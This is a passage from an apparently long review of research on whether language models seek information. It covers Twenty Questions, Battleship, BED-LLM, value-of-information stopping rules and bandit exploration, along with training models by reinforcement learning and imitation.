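- If the player asks about A first, the game is over after one question 70% of the time. Otherwise it takes one more question if the target is B and two more if it is C or D. The average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.5 questions, and the worst case is three.
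- If the player first asks whether the target is A or B, the game always takes two questions.

Asking about A is the better choice on average, but splitting the candidates two and two is better in the worst case. Expected information gain is also higher for the question about A (0.88 bits) than for the even split (0.72 bits).

The conflict disappears when all candidates are equally likely and the player can always split them evenly. Cui and colleagues prove that if the number of candidates is also a power of two, halving is best by both standards.

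When no even split is available, the best worst-case strategy may involve choosing questions at random. In one example, there are three candidates, and each of the three possible questions singles out a different one. If the player always starts with the same question, an opponent who knows this will pick a target that the question doesn't single out, and the player will need two questions. If the player chooses the first question at random, every target has a one in three chance of being found immediately, and the expected number of questions is 5/3 whatever the opponent picks.

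Their method, also called Game of Thought, applies this idea to longer games. A language model suggests three questions, sorts the remaining items by the answer to each, and repeats this for possible follow-up questions, up to three questions ahead. A program then calculates the probability of asking each question so that no item takes too long to find, and draws a question at random with those probabilities.

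The table shows how many questions GPT-4.1 needed for the hardest item in each set. With direct prompting, the model simply asks its next question. The expected-gain search, an earlier method by Hu and colleagues, looks ahead in the same way but picks the question with the highest expected gain. The "perfect halving" column shows how many questions would always be enough if each one split the remaining items as evenly as possible.

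| Set | Items | Perfect halving | Direct prompting | Expected-gain search | Game of Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common things | 136 | 8 | 13.8 | 11 | 10.2 |
| Mostly animals | 128 | 7 | 16.2 | 13 | 11.8 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 25 | 5 | 7.8 | 9 | 7.4 |
| Diseases | 100 | 7 | 16.8 | 13 | 12.2 |
| Car faults | 59 | 6 | 12.7 | 9 | 7.9 |

Game of Thought had the best worst-case result in every set. Its worst-case figures are averages over ten games with the hardest item, so single games could take longer. On the breeds, choosing questions by expected gain gave a worse worst case than letting GPT-4.1 ask questions without restriction. This can happen because choosing by expected gain aims to shorten the average game rather than the longest one. On the diseases, the two search methods had similar averages with Qwen 2.5.

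The direct prompting results are more informative about the models themselves. GPT-4.1 needed up to 16 or 17 questions for sets where seven halving questions would always have been enough. This study's two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5, are older than most of the models Huang and colleagues tested.

### Has the model just recalled how to play?

A model can ask good questions in Twenty Questions without aiming to reduce uncertainty. People have written a lot about how to play the game well, so a model could have learned from its training text that players start with "Is it alive?" and then move through narrower categories. Following this pattern would often produce large information gains, even if the model never compared how its questions divide the candidates.

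The models may also just be following instructions. Every prompt in these studies tells the model to ask questions, and the one for Guess My City also tells it to halve the possibilities. The prompt for Huang and colleagues' open game doesn't mention halving, so recall is the more serious objection there.

Researchers could test for recall by changing the odds. With the four candidates above, a player told that A has a 70% chance should ask about A first to keep the game short on average, while a player who has only memorised the halving rule would split the candidates two and two. Researchers could also make up objects with arbitrary features, so that familiar category questions no longer work. None of the three 2026 studies tests recall directly in this way, but some of their results are relevant.

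The models adapt somewhat to the candidates. In Guess My City, Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.64 bits per turn when it could see the remaining cities and 0.35 when it couldn't, whereas a fixed series of questions would have gained about the same in both versions. However, the visible list also made it easier to know when to name a city, which would raise the gain per turn even if the earlier questions were no better.

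GPT-4.1 also departed from the usual questions when Cui and colleagues told it to split the items as evenly as possible. It sometimes asked about spelling, for instance whether the item's name starts with a letter from A to M, which is unusual in Twenty Questions but can divide a list evenly. This suggests that GPT-4.1 can look for an even split beyond the standard categories, at least when told to split evenly. The prompt used for the results in the table told the model to avoid such questions. With the instruction to split evenly and without that restriction, direct prompting needed 12.9 questions instead of 16.2 for the hardest item in the mostly-animals set.

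Other results fit recall better. Of the 128 items in that set, 96 are animals, so learning that the target is an animal still leaves most of the list. With the prompt that ruled out spelling questions, Qwen 2.5 needed up to 19.2 questions for this set but only 12.7 for the 136 common things, as would be expected of a player who relies on broad categories. But the animals may also be harder to tell apart, since the search methods took longer with this set too.

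Cui and colleagues came closest to a test with changed stakes. They gave one of the 25 cat and dog breeds a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1. The penalty was the number of questions multiplied by the target's weight. If the target is the high-weight breed, asking about it first gives a penalty of 100, while repeatedly halving the candidates gives about 500. If the target is another breed, asking about the high-weight breed first adds only 1 to the penalty. The best first question is therefore whether the target is the high-weight breed, although this gains little information if all breeds are equally likely.

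Game of Thought chose this question when the researchers added it to the list by hand, and did much worse when they didn't. The model evidently didn't reliably suggest the question itself, even though its prompt listed the weights and explained the penalty. We would expect this from a model that keeps to its usual questions when the rules change, but it could also mean that the model didn't work out what the penalty implied. The researchers designed the test to study how the quality of the suggestions affects their method, not to detect recall.

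### Asking when the rules are unfamiliar

Huang and colleagues also tested models on logic puzzles, where the usual opening questions of Twenty Questions are useless. Each puzzle gives the model arbitrary rules about a person called Alice, such as "if Alice is plain and proud, she is smart", and some facts about her. The model has to determine whether she is smart. It can ask about one attribute per turn and answer at any point. The researchers know exactly which missing facts would settle the question.

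When three facts were missing, GPT-5 gathered enough information to settle the question in 96% of puzzles and Qwen3-30B in 28%. Qwen3-30B often answered too soon. Its rate rose to 53% when the researchers rejected any answer it gave before it had asked three questions.

GPT-5's result can't come from memorised questions about animals and objects, since the model had to use the rules in the prompt to work out which facts mattered. It could still have learned a general method for such puzzles, like working backward from the conclusion.

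The researchers also tested how much the models' question-asking depended on the prompt. The standard prompt included a warning that the given facts were insufficient and that the model must ask questions before answering. Without it, the share of puzzles in which Qwen3-4B gathered enough information fell by 14 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's share changed by half a point, well within the normal variation between runs. In a similar task about gene networks, removing the warning lowered Qwen3-30B's share by 14 points and again had no measurable effect on GPT-5-mini.

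Smaller models therefore ask questions partly because the prompt encourages them to, while GPT-5-mini needs less encouragement. But even the shorter prompt told the model to ask about an attribute whenever it lacked enough information. The model also needed the missing facts to answer correctly, which could be the only reason it asked.

In 82% of puzzles with three missing facts, GPT-5 kept asking questions after it had enough information to answer, although the prompt told it to use as few questions as possible. It might value information for its own sake, or it might not yet have inferred the answer from the information it had. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test whether GPT-5 could already answer correctly when it asked the extra question, and whether it would still ask if the question carried a penalty.

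## Battleship, outside Bayesian help and the choice between asking and acting

Players in Twenty Questions do little except ask questions, but players in Battleship win by hitting hidden ships, and questions only help them decide where to shoot. On each turn, a player either asks a question or takes a shot, so researchers can see when a model stops gathering information and acts, as well as how good its questions are.

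In *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the partly uncovered boards from Rothe and colleagues' study. Its questions had an average expected information gain of 0.66 to 0.77 bits, compared with 1.27 for people's. When GPT-4 suggested ten questions and a program kept the one with the highest expected gain, the selected questions beat the human average.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, moved from single questions to whole games.

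### A game for a Captain and a Spotter

This version of Battleship has two players. The Captain starts with a blank eight-by-eight board that hides four ships, each two to five squares long. The Spotter sees the whole board but can only answer "yes" or "no". On each turn, the Captain either shoots at a square, which uncovers it, or asks the Spotter a question. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions, and the game ends when all the ships are sunk or the shots run out.

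The main measure is a *targeting score* between 0 and 1. It combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship squares that the Captain found, and it is high only if both are high. Questions don't count as shots and don't lower the score, so the only drawback of asking one now is that the Captain has one fewer to ask later.

Shots also give information, so asking and shooting don't separate neatly into exploration and exploitation. Random shots hit a ship 21% of the time, so learning whether a typical square holds a ship gives about 0.74 bits. A yes/no question gives at most 1 bit, and less if the Spotter sometimes makes mistakes. Questions have the advantage that they can cover many squares at once and never count as misses.

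### How people played

Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs. Players earned 20 cents for each hit and lost 10 cents for each miss. The instructions also made the bonus depend on asking thoughtful questions, so finding the ships was not people's only reason to ask.

Pairs that asked more questions generally had higher targeting scores (correlation 0.68). This doesn't prove that the questions caused the better scores, since careful players may both ask more and aim better. Strategies varied widely. Some Captains alternated between questions and shots, while others asked a series of questions before firing.

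The researchers also tested 15 language models as Spotters on 931 questions from the human games that had agreed correct answers. The human Spotters answered 92.5% correctly. Answering directly, GPT-4o-mini was right 52.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 92.8%. Many models did worse when a question depended on earlier turns, such as whether "it" is in a certain row. GPT-4o answered 73% of self-contained questions correctly and 60% of the others, while people answered about 92% of both kinds correctly.

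Accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points on average when the models reasoned in writing and then wrote a short Python program to compute the answer from the board. With this method, GPT-5 answered 94% of questions correctly. It served as the Spotter in all the tests of Captains, so no Captain did better because it had a more accurate Spotter.

### Weak Captains and a strong one

Llama-4-Scout (a small model from Meta), GPT-4o and GPT-5 played as Captain without outside help. Each played 54 games, three on each of the 18 boards that people had used. The table also includes two programs that never ask questions. One fires at random, and the other calculates which square is most likely to hold a ship and fires there.

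| Captain | Targeting score | Shots | Questions | Bits per question | Questions that gain nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shots | 0.317 | 40.0 | 0 | – | – |
| Likeliest square | 0.614 | 28.8 | 0 | – | – |
| People | 0.615 | 28.3 | 8.2 | 0.35 | 3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 30.4 | 14.9 | 0.24 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 36.6 | 14.1 | 0.30 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 0.2% |

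The calculation of information gain assumes that the Spotter answers wrongly 10% of the time, so a question can gain at most 0.53 bits. GPT-5 came close to this limit and needed fewer shots than people did. Llama-4-Scout scored only slightly better than random shooting, although it used almost all the questions it was allowed. Nearly one in five of its questions could provide no new information, because the answer already followed from the information it had.

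The two weaker models asked far more questions than people or GPT-5 but learned less from each one, so asking a lot of questions is poor evidence of seeking information well. Llama-4-Scout also tended to use up its questions at the start, while people and GPT-5 kept some for later, when the answers could depend on what their shots had uncovered.

People asked about eight questions per game but did no better than the program that asked none. Asking evidently helped them, but a program can make up for having no answers by weighing all the evidence from its shots.

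### What the outside program does

Grand and colleagues then gave the models a program that takes over some of the Captain's decisions. It works as follows.

1. *Sample possible boards.* There are about a billion ways to place the ships, too many to test every question on all of them. The program works with a weighted sample of boards that fit the squares uncovered so far.
2. *Update the weights after an answer.* The program does this as Huang and colleagues did for their candidates, but multiplies a board's weight by 0.9 if the answer is true of it and by 0.1 if it is false. A false answer therefore makes the correct board less likely without ruling it out.
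3. *Turn questions into programs.* The model suggests up to ten questions. A language model translates each one into a Python function that returns "yes" or "no" for any board.
4. *Calculate the expected gain.* The program runs each function on the sampled boards and adds up the weights of those that return "yes". If the total is p, the expected gain is H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1), where H(x) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability x.
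5. *Ask the best question.* The program picks the question with the highest expected gain.

The subtraction in step 4 removes the uncertainty that comes only from the Spotter's mistakes. If half the weight is on "yes", the question gains 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If one eighth of the weight is on "yes", it gains 0.72 − 0.47 = 0.25 bits, compared with 0.54 bits if the Spotter were perfectly reliable.

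The program can also choose the shots. For each covered square, it adds up the weights of the boards that have a ship there, and it shoots at the square with the highest total.

Finally, the program can decide whether to ask or shoot. It compares the best shot's current chance of hitting with the average chance the best shot would have after the answer to the best question. It multiplies the later chance by 0.95 to slightly favor acting now. For example, if the best shot has a 40% chance now and an answer would raise this to 50% on average, the program asks, because 0.95 × 50% = 47.5%, which is more than 40%. If an answer would raise the chance only to 42%, the program shoots, because 0.95 × 42% = 39.9%, which is less than 40%.

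### Better questions, but little better play

When the program picked the questions, the average information gain per question rose from 0.242 to 0.469 bits for Llama-4-Scout and from 0.296 to 0.476 bits for GPT-4o. Questions that could yield no information almost disappeared.

This hardly improved the games. The next table shows the targeting score when the program takes over one or more decisions. Grand and colleagues didn't run the last version with GPT-5 because of the cost.

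| Captain | Model alone | Program picks questions | Program picks shots | Program picks both | Program also decides when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.685 | 0.741 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.471 | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.722 | – |

Most of the improvement came from having the program pick the shots. The two weaker models could not choose good shots even when they had good answers, much as some questioners in Twenty Questions narrowed the candidates but failed to name the target. Better questions also helped once the program was picking the shots. For Llama-4-Scout, having the program choose the questions too raised the score from 0.685 to 0.741.

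With all three parts, Llama-4-Scout needed fewer shots than people in 82% of comparisons on the same board, and fewer than GPT-5 in 67%. Without the program, the figures were 8% and 0%. The 54 games cost about $1.44 with Llama-4-Scout and the full program, $51 with GPT-4o and the full program, and $144 with GPT-5 alone.

The program's designers gave it an exact description of how ships can lie on the board, an advantage that people and unaided models lack. Grand and colleagues note that in less tidy tasks, a system might have to learn such a description first.

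GPT-5 did not clearly benefit from the program. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already use effective versions of these strategies internally. Its high scores are consistent with that idea, but a model could also play this well by other means.

The approach also worked in the game Guess Who?, where the player had eight questions and one guess to identify one of 100 characters. When the program chose both the questions and the guess, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 90%, and Llama-4-Scout's rate rose from 30% to 72%.

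### BED-LLM: calculating with the model's own predictions

The Battleship program can generate possible boards because the rules define them. An open game of Twenty Questions comes with no list of candidates, so *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gets one from the language model itself. The name refers to Bayesian experimental design, which means choosing each experiment by how much we expect to learn from it.

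Each turn has four steps:

1. The model lists varied candidates that might be the target. The program then has the model check each candidate against all earlier answers and drops those that conflict with them. The remaining candidates count as equally likely.
2. The model suggests several questions that should divide the candidates into roughly equal groups.
3. For every question and candidate, the model gives the probability of each answer if that candidate were the target. The program uses these probabilities to calculate the question's expected gain.
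4. The program asks the question with the highest expected gain and adds the answer to the history.

If only one candidate remains, the program names it.

The calculation in step 3 has two parts:

expected gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the target is known.

The second part matters for questions that would be hard to answer even if we knew the target. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game about famous people. If we ask whether the person is European, the uncertainty in the answer is 0.97 bits. Knowing who the person is would reduce it to 0.17 bits, so the expected gain is 0.80 bits. If we ask whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, the uncertainty is 0.89 bits. Knowing who the person is would only reduce it to 0.88 bits, so the expected gain is 0.01 bits.

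A simpler method, *splitting*, assumes that each question has a definite answer for every candidate and picks the question that divides the candidates most evenly. It can therefore rate the question about metal too highly.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the methods with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Qwen2.5-72B and two Llama 3 models. The model had to identify 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, one per game, without seeing the lists. A second copy of the model answered its questions. The table shows the six models' average success rate after 20 questions.

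| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Prompting with chain of thought | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| Splitting | 75% | 52% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| BED-LLM, but without dropping conflicting candidates | 33% | 29% | 18% |

BED-LLM beat both plain prompting and splitting with every model on every set. With GPT-4o, it found 93% of the animals, compared with 83% for splitting and 45% for plain prompting. Its advantage also held when a different model answered the questions.

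The last row shows that without the check against earlier answers, BED-LLM did no better overall than plain prompting. The models often list candidates that earlier answers have ruled out, so a question may only divide impossible candidates evenly, which teaches the player nothing. The check also improves the final guess, so the success rates don't measure only the quality of the questions.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried BED-LLM on film recommendations, where the model could ask a simulated user five multiple-choice questions. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but the improvement was smaller than in Twenty Questions.

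All six models are older and answer without long reasoning, so we can't tell from the table how much a current reasoning model would gain. GPT-5's results in Battleship suggest that the benefit could be much smaller.

### When a question is not worth its price

A player can use expected information gain to choose which question to ask, but not to decide when to stop asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem with an idea from decision theory, that a question is worth asking only if the expected improvement in the player's next action outweighs the burden of asking it.

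Their method first finds the action with the highest expected reward on current beliefs. It then calculates the expected reward of the best action after each possible answer, and averages these according to how likely the answers are. The difference is the value of the question:

value = average best reward after the answer − best reward now.

If no question has a value above its cost, the program stops asking and acts.

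Suppose a player thinks there is a 97% chance that a hidden animal is an alpaca and a 3% chance that it is a llama. A correct guess earns 1 point. Asking one more question would reveal the animal but deduct 0.05 points. Guessing now earns 0.97 points on average, and guessing after the answer earns 1 before the deduction. The question adds 0.03 points, which is less than the 0.05 deducted, so the player should guess now.

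Now suppose the player is a doctor choosing between two diagnoses with the same odds, and the right one earns 10 points. Deciding now earns 9.7 points on average and deciding after the answer earns 10, so the question is worth 0.3 points and the doctor should ask. The two cases differ only in their stakes, and the expected information gain is 0.19 bits in both.

As in the earlier example with two levers, information that can't change the choice is worth nothing. Suppose the player is 80% sure of the alpaca, and the answer to a question is equally likely to raise this to 95% or lower it to 65%. The answer would provide 0.11 bits of information on average, but the player would guess "alpaca" either way.

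This last example also shows a weakness of the method, which looks only one question ahead. Two such questions might change the guess if both answers counted against the alpaca, but the program would assign no value to the first. The problem is worse at the start of a long game. With 100 equally likely animals, a question that halves the list raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so it adds only 0.01 points to the expected score. If each question deducts 0.05 points, the program should stop asking at once, although seven halving questions would identify the animal for a total deduction of 0.35 points.

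### How the stopping rule performed

Dong and colleagues tested the method on a game with 100 animals, where a correct guess earned 1 point, and on a medical version with 15 diseases, where a correct diagnosis earned 10 points. They also tried it on flight recommendations and online shopping. The language model suggested questions and estimated how likely each candidate was before and after each possible answer.

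With a penalty of 0.05 per question, GPT-4.1 using this method asked about 11 questions in the animal game and 8 in the medical one, and was right 74% and 78% of the time, respectively. Its combined score, which weighs ten animal games against one diagnosis, was 9.07, compared with 8.30 for the best alternative, always asking ten questions. With a penalty of 0.01, always asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher than the method, 14.40 to 14.14.

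Two example games show the effect of the stakes. In the animal game, the value-of-information program stopped after eight questions and guessed correctly, while a rule that stops at 90% confidence asked 17. In the medical game, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the program asked four more.

With 100 equally likely animals, the program should have given up the animal game at once, but it didn't. In the example game, it valued the opening question at 0.26 points instead of 0.01, which suggests that GPT-4.1's probability estimates were too confident, at least after an imagined answer. The mistake probably helped here, because looking one step ahead with accurate estimates would have made the program stop asking.

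The same kind of mistake is harmful when the penalty per question is high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method beat every alternative at penalties of up to 0.05, but at 0.10 it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for the best confidence rule. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, worse than the score of 0 for never asking. A method with accurate estimates would ask only questions whose average benefit at least matched the penalty, so it shouldn't do worse than never asking. This one must have overestimated the value of its questions or had bad luck.

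### Where the pursuit of information resides

The code of these programs specifies their objectives. The part of the Battleship program that picks questions maximizes information, whether or not the answer would help with the next shot. The value-of-information method asks a question only if the answer should lead to a better action. We can't infer the objective of the language model inside the system from either of these.

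Whether BED-LLM seeks information or avoids it depends on a line of code that the researchers wrote. If we changed that line to choose the question with the lowest expected information gain, the system would avoid information, even though at the start of a game the language model would still receive the same prompts, suggest the same questions and predict the same answers.

The model still contributes a great deal. A program can only ask questions that the model suggests, and BED-LLM's calculation relies on the model's predictions of the answers. The prompts also tell the model to suggest informative questions, so its suggestions already tend to be useful. Since the whole system seeks information, its good results are weak evidence that the model itself has that goal.

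The version of BED-LLM in which the model picks the question supports this. The model received the same kind of candidate questions as in the full method, with a prompt to choose the most informative one. Its average success rate over all three sets was 39%, compared with 71% when the program chose. Since the program calculated the information gains from the model's own predictions, the difference came from how each used that information. This doesn't show that the models ignored information gain, because comparing several questions over many possible targets is hard without a calculation.

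In Battleship, the program also made the choice of model much less important. Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o were 0.08 points apart by themselves and 0.02 apart with the full program. Scores obtained with outside help partly reflect that help, and a similar caution applies to the bandit studies in which the prompt supplied a summary of the history or ready-made UCB scores.

Using a tool arguably doesn't make a goal any less one's own. A doctor who uses a spreadsheet to choose the next test is still the one who wants the diagnosis. If a model decided without instructions to write a program like BED-LLM and then followed its recommendations, we would have some reason to say that the model was seeking information. In these studies, however, the researchers wrote the program and had it make the choice, so the model never had to decide whether the information was worth having.

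GPT-5's games without the program are more relevant to what a model pursues. But even in those games, once GPT-5 had chosen to ask a question, the prompt instructed it to ask the one that would "gain the most information possible", so good questions could come from following instructions.

The choice between asking and shooting was freer, because the prompt described both options without recommending either. GPT-5 left about seven of its 15 questions unused, although asking didn't lower its score. A player that valued information for its own sake would have had a reason to use them all, and one that wanted only to save shots would probably have asked more than GPT-5 did, since GPT-4o with the full program asked 15 questions and needed about three fewer shots. But GPT-5 may have taken the prompt's instruction to find the ships "as efficiently as possible" to mean using few questions as well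 as few shots.

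## Training models to explore and to ask

An outside program can pick a model's questions without changing the model's weights. Training changes the weights, and the model then has to explore or ask without the program's help. Researchers mostly train models by imitation or reinforcement learning. In *imitation*, the model learns to reproduce the choices of an expert, such as UCB. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own choices, and a training program adjusts the weights to make choices followed by high reward more likely.

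Both kinds of training can improve scores a lot, so weak exploration isn't a fixed limit of these models. It is less clear what the models learn. A model trained on reward might learn to seek useful information in general, or it might just learn a few habits that increase reward on the training tasks.

### Three failures in Gemma 2

Before training any models, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, 2025) examined why language models play bandits badly. They used the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions (2B, 9B and 27B) of Gemma 2, a family of freely downloadable Google models. The models pressed coloured buttons for 50 rounds. Each button had an average reward between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around that average.

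*Greediness* means settling on the best of the few options tried so far. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger models 65%. Without chain of thought, all three tried only about 25%. They tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten rounds. When the options had numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost 90% of them, so the wording matters here too.

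Leaving arms untried isn't always a mistake. With 20 arms, the largest models tried only nine (45%). But the best of nine random arms has an average reward of about 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the best of all 20, and 50 noisy rounds are too few to find the best of the 20 reliably. The two larger models had lower regret than UCB in these games, which the researchers attribute to the games being short.

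*Frequency bias* means repeating the action that appears most often in the prompt, even if its rewards are low. To measure it, the researchers took short histories of random choices, repeated the last choice up to 100 times, and recorded how likely the model was to choose each arm next. Excluding cases where the repeated arm also had the best rewards, the 2B model favoured that arm 96% of the time and the 27B model 14%. GPT-3 showed a similar bias in the horizon task. Frequency bias is the opposite of directed exploration, because the most repeated arm is the one the player knows best.

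The *knowing-doing gap* means working out the right action and then taking a different one. The researchers told the 27B model to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and choose accordingly. They counted its calculation as correct in the 87% of rounds where it gave the highest score to the same button as a real UCB calculation. In those rounds, the model chose the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and UCB's choice only 21% of the time. Elsewhere the paper gives 64% instead of 58%, perhaps because one figure is a share of all rounds and the other a share of rounds with correct calculations.

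In one example, the model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It gave every untried button an infinite score, as UCB does, but then chose green because its score was "high enough to warrant another try".

This example is more typical than it may seem. A choice counts as greedy only if it differs from UCB's. Once the model has tried every button, UCB chooses the highest-scoring tried button, so the model must have made every greedy choice while at least one button was untried. In those rounds, the model only has to notice that a button is untried to calculate correctly. The experiment therefore shows that the model often put off trying new buttons even after writing that they had the highest score. It provides much less evidence about whether the model can compare the uncertainty of buttons it has already tried.

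### Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models. Training repeated three steps:

1. The model plays 16 bandits for 50 rounds each. In every round it writes some reasoning and a choice, using up to 256 tokens.
2. The program adds up the rewards that follow each choice and compares the total with what it would expect at that point in the game.
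3. The program adjusts the weights so that reasoning and choices followed by more reward than expected become more likely.

The model lost 5 points for an answer without a valid choice. The bandits came from a pool of 512, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising one good button.

Regret fell for both models. After 30,000 updates, the 2B model tried about half of the ten arms, 12 percentage points more than before. Its frequency bias weakened when the history repeated an arm no more than ten times, but remained strong with many repetitions. With ten or fewer repetitions, the model chose the repeated arm 35% of the time, down from 70%, and chose arms that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far 35% of the time, up from 8%. Those last choices could be exploration or noise.

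The paper also concludes that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but it reports measurements of that gap only for the 27B model before training. We therefore don't know how much more often a trained model would act on its own calculations.

Written reasoning was essential. Without it, training barely brought the 2B model up to the level the untrained version reached with reasoning. Raising the token limit to 512 brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model.

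The trained 2B model still left half the buttons untried, so the researchers tested several additions. One was an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward of 1 during training whenever the model chose a button for the first time in a game. This raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70% and reduced regret further. However, the bonus rewards novelty rather than information, because the model gets no bonus for pressing a noisy button again, even though a single result reveals little about the button's average.

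The most effective addition was also the simplest, a rule that every button must be tried once at the start. With this rule, the 27B model performed almost as well as UCB. Its main weakness was evidently in gathering evidence, since it chose well once every button had been tried.

### Learning from an expert algorithm

If a good algorithm already exists, a model can learn from its choices. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, on games that UCB had played. Their tasks included recommending clothes and recommending films to viewers with different tastes. They report that the training carried over to other tasks and that small trained models could explore better than larger untrained ones. On the film task, the trained model came close to UCB.

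Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B model to imitate UCB. After training on 32,000 games played by UCB, the model had about the same regret as UCB, whether or not the examples included UCB's calculations.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning and examined how the trained models played as well as how much they earned. They used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on five-armed bandits. The prompt listed how often the model had chosen each arm and its average reward. They tested four kinds of training:

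- *Imitation* used 32,000 single decisions by UCB, each with the full calculation written out.
- The *payout reward* was whatever the chosen arm paid.
- The *strategic reward* depended on the arm's true average, which the training program knew but the model didn't.
- The *algorithmic reward* was 1 if the model made the same choice as UCB would have made in that situation, and 0 otherwise. The model had to find its own way of reaching that choice.

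The strategic reward removes the luck from a single payout. Its formula is

reward = (average of chosen arm − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average).

If the arms' averages range from 0 to 2, choosing an arm with an average of 1.5 always earns 0.75, even when the arm's payout in that round is negative.

Training games lasted 50 rounds, and test games lasted 300. The next table shows results for the 7B model on bandits whose payouts vary around a fixed average, the same kind used in training. The last column shows the share of games in which the player never chose the best arm after round 150.

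| Player | Reward per round, first 50 | Reward per round, all 300 | Rounds on best arm | Rounds on leading arm | Best arm lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 25% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 79% | 85% | 0% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 5% |
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Imitation | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 6% |
| Payout reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 5% |
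| Strategic reward | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 6% |
| Algorithmic reward | 0.92 | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9% |

### Higher average reward, more lost arms

All four kinds of training raised the average reward, but the trained models lost the best arm in some games, which the untrained model never did. Among the trained models, the one trained with the algorithmic reward chose the best arm in the largest share of rounds but also lost it in the most games.

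A model can have a good average even if it plays some games very badly, as with GPT-4 in the 2024 study. Chen and colleagues found that in each game, the trained model chose the best arm either almost always or very rarely. A player that chose it 95% of the time in nine games out of ten and never in the tenth would still average about 86%.

The untrained model still chose arms other than the leading one in more than a third of its rounds, so it kept returning to the best arm partly because it hardly settled on any arm. Its perfect record therefore isn't a sign of good exploration either. In the terms of the 2024 study, training moved the model away from uniform-like failures and towards suffix failures.

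The table also suggests why training didn't prevent this. In the first 50 rounds, the length of a training game, greedy choice earned as much as UCB and more than Thompson sampling. It lost the best arm in a quarter of games, but in such short games the reward it missed as a result didn't exceed the reward it gained by exploring less. Training a model to earn as much as possible over 50 rounds therefore does little to teach it the extra exploration that would help over 300.

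With 64 test games, the 9% failure rate is six games and UCB's 5% is three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between six failures and the untrained model's zero would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

### How a copy of UCB became greedier than UCB

The payout and strategic rewards depend on how good the chosen arm is, so some greedy behavior is unsurprising. But with the algorithmic reward, the model became greedier than UCB even though it was rewarded only for agreeing with UCB, which explores.

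Part of the explanation is that UCB usually picks the leading arm. In its own games, it did so in 83% of the first 50 rounds, and more often later. A model can therefore earn most of the reward by learning to pick the leading arm, and the few rounds in which UCB explores have little influence on training.

The model's written reasoning shows what it learned instead. In 98% of cases it mentioned a formula that resembles UCB's but has a different bonus:

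UCB's bonus = 0.5 × √(log *t* / *n*)

learned bonus = 0.5 × √(log(*n* + 1) / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of rounds played and *n* is the number of times the player has chosen the arm. UCB's bonus grows while the player ignores an arm, but the learned bonus stays the same because *n* doesn't change.

Suppose the best arm does badly on its only trial. Under UCB, its bonus grows to about 0.99 by round 50 and 1.19 by round 300, so UCB is likely to try it again eventually. Under the learned formula, the bonus stays at 0.42. If another arm's average remains more than 0.42 higher, the model never returns to the best arm. Single payouts typically differ from the arm's average by about 1, so one unlucky result can easily create such a gap.

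The model didn't follow even this formula exactly. It often miscalculated, and when it departed from the formula, it chose the leading arm more than 86% of the time. Early in training, it had written the correct UCB formula but made arithmetic mistakes.

The trained 7B models stayed competitive with the standard algorithms in games six times as long as those in training, and when the researchers switched them between bandits with varying payouts and bandits that pay only 1 or 0. After a switch, models trained with the algorithmic reward performed more consistently than those trained with the payout or strategic rewards.

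A model trained by imitation only on payouts of 1 and 0 made systematic mistakes in simple arithmetic with negative rewards, and then often ignored its own results. A smaller 3B model did not improve at all with the strategic reward, though it could learn from UCB's choices.

### Training on the information in a question

Twenty Questions allows researchers to reward information gathering more directly than bandit tasks do. In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, an early example, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on games with eight visible candidates.

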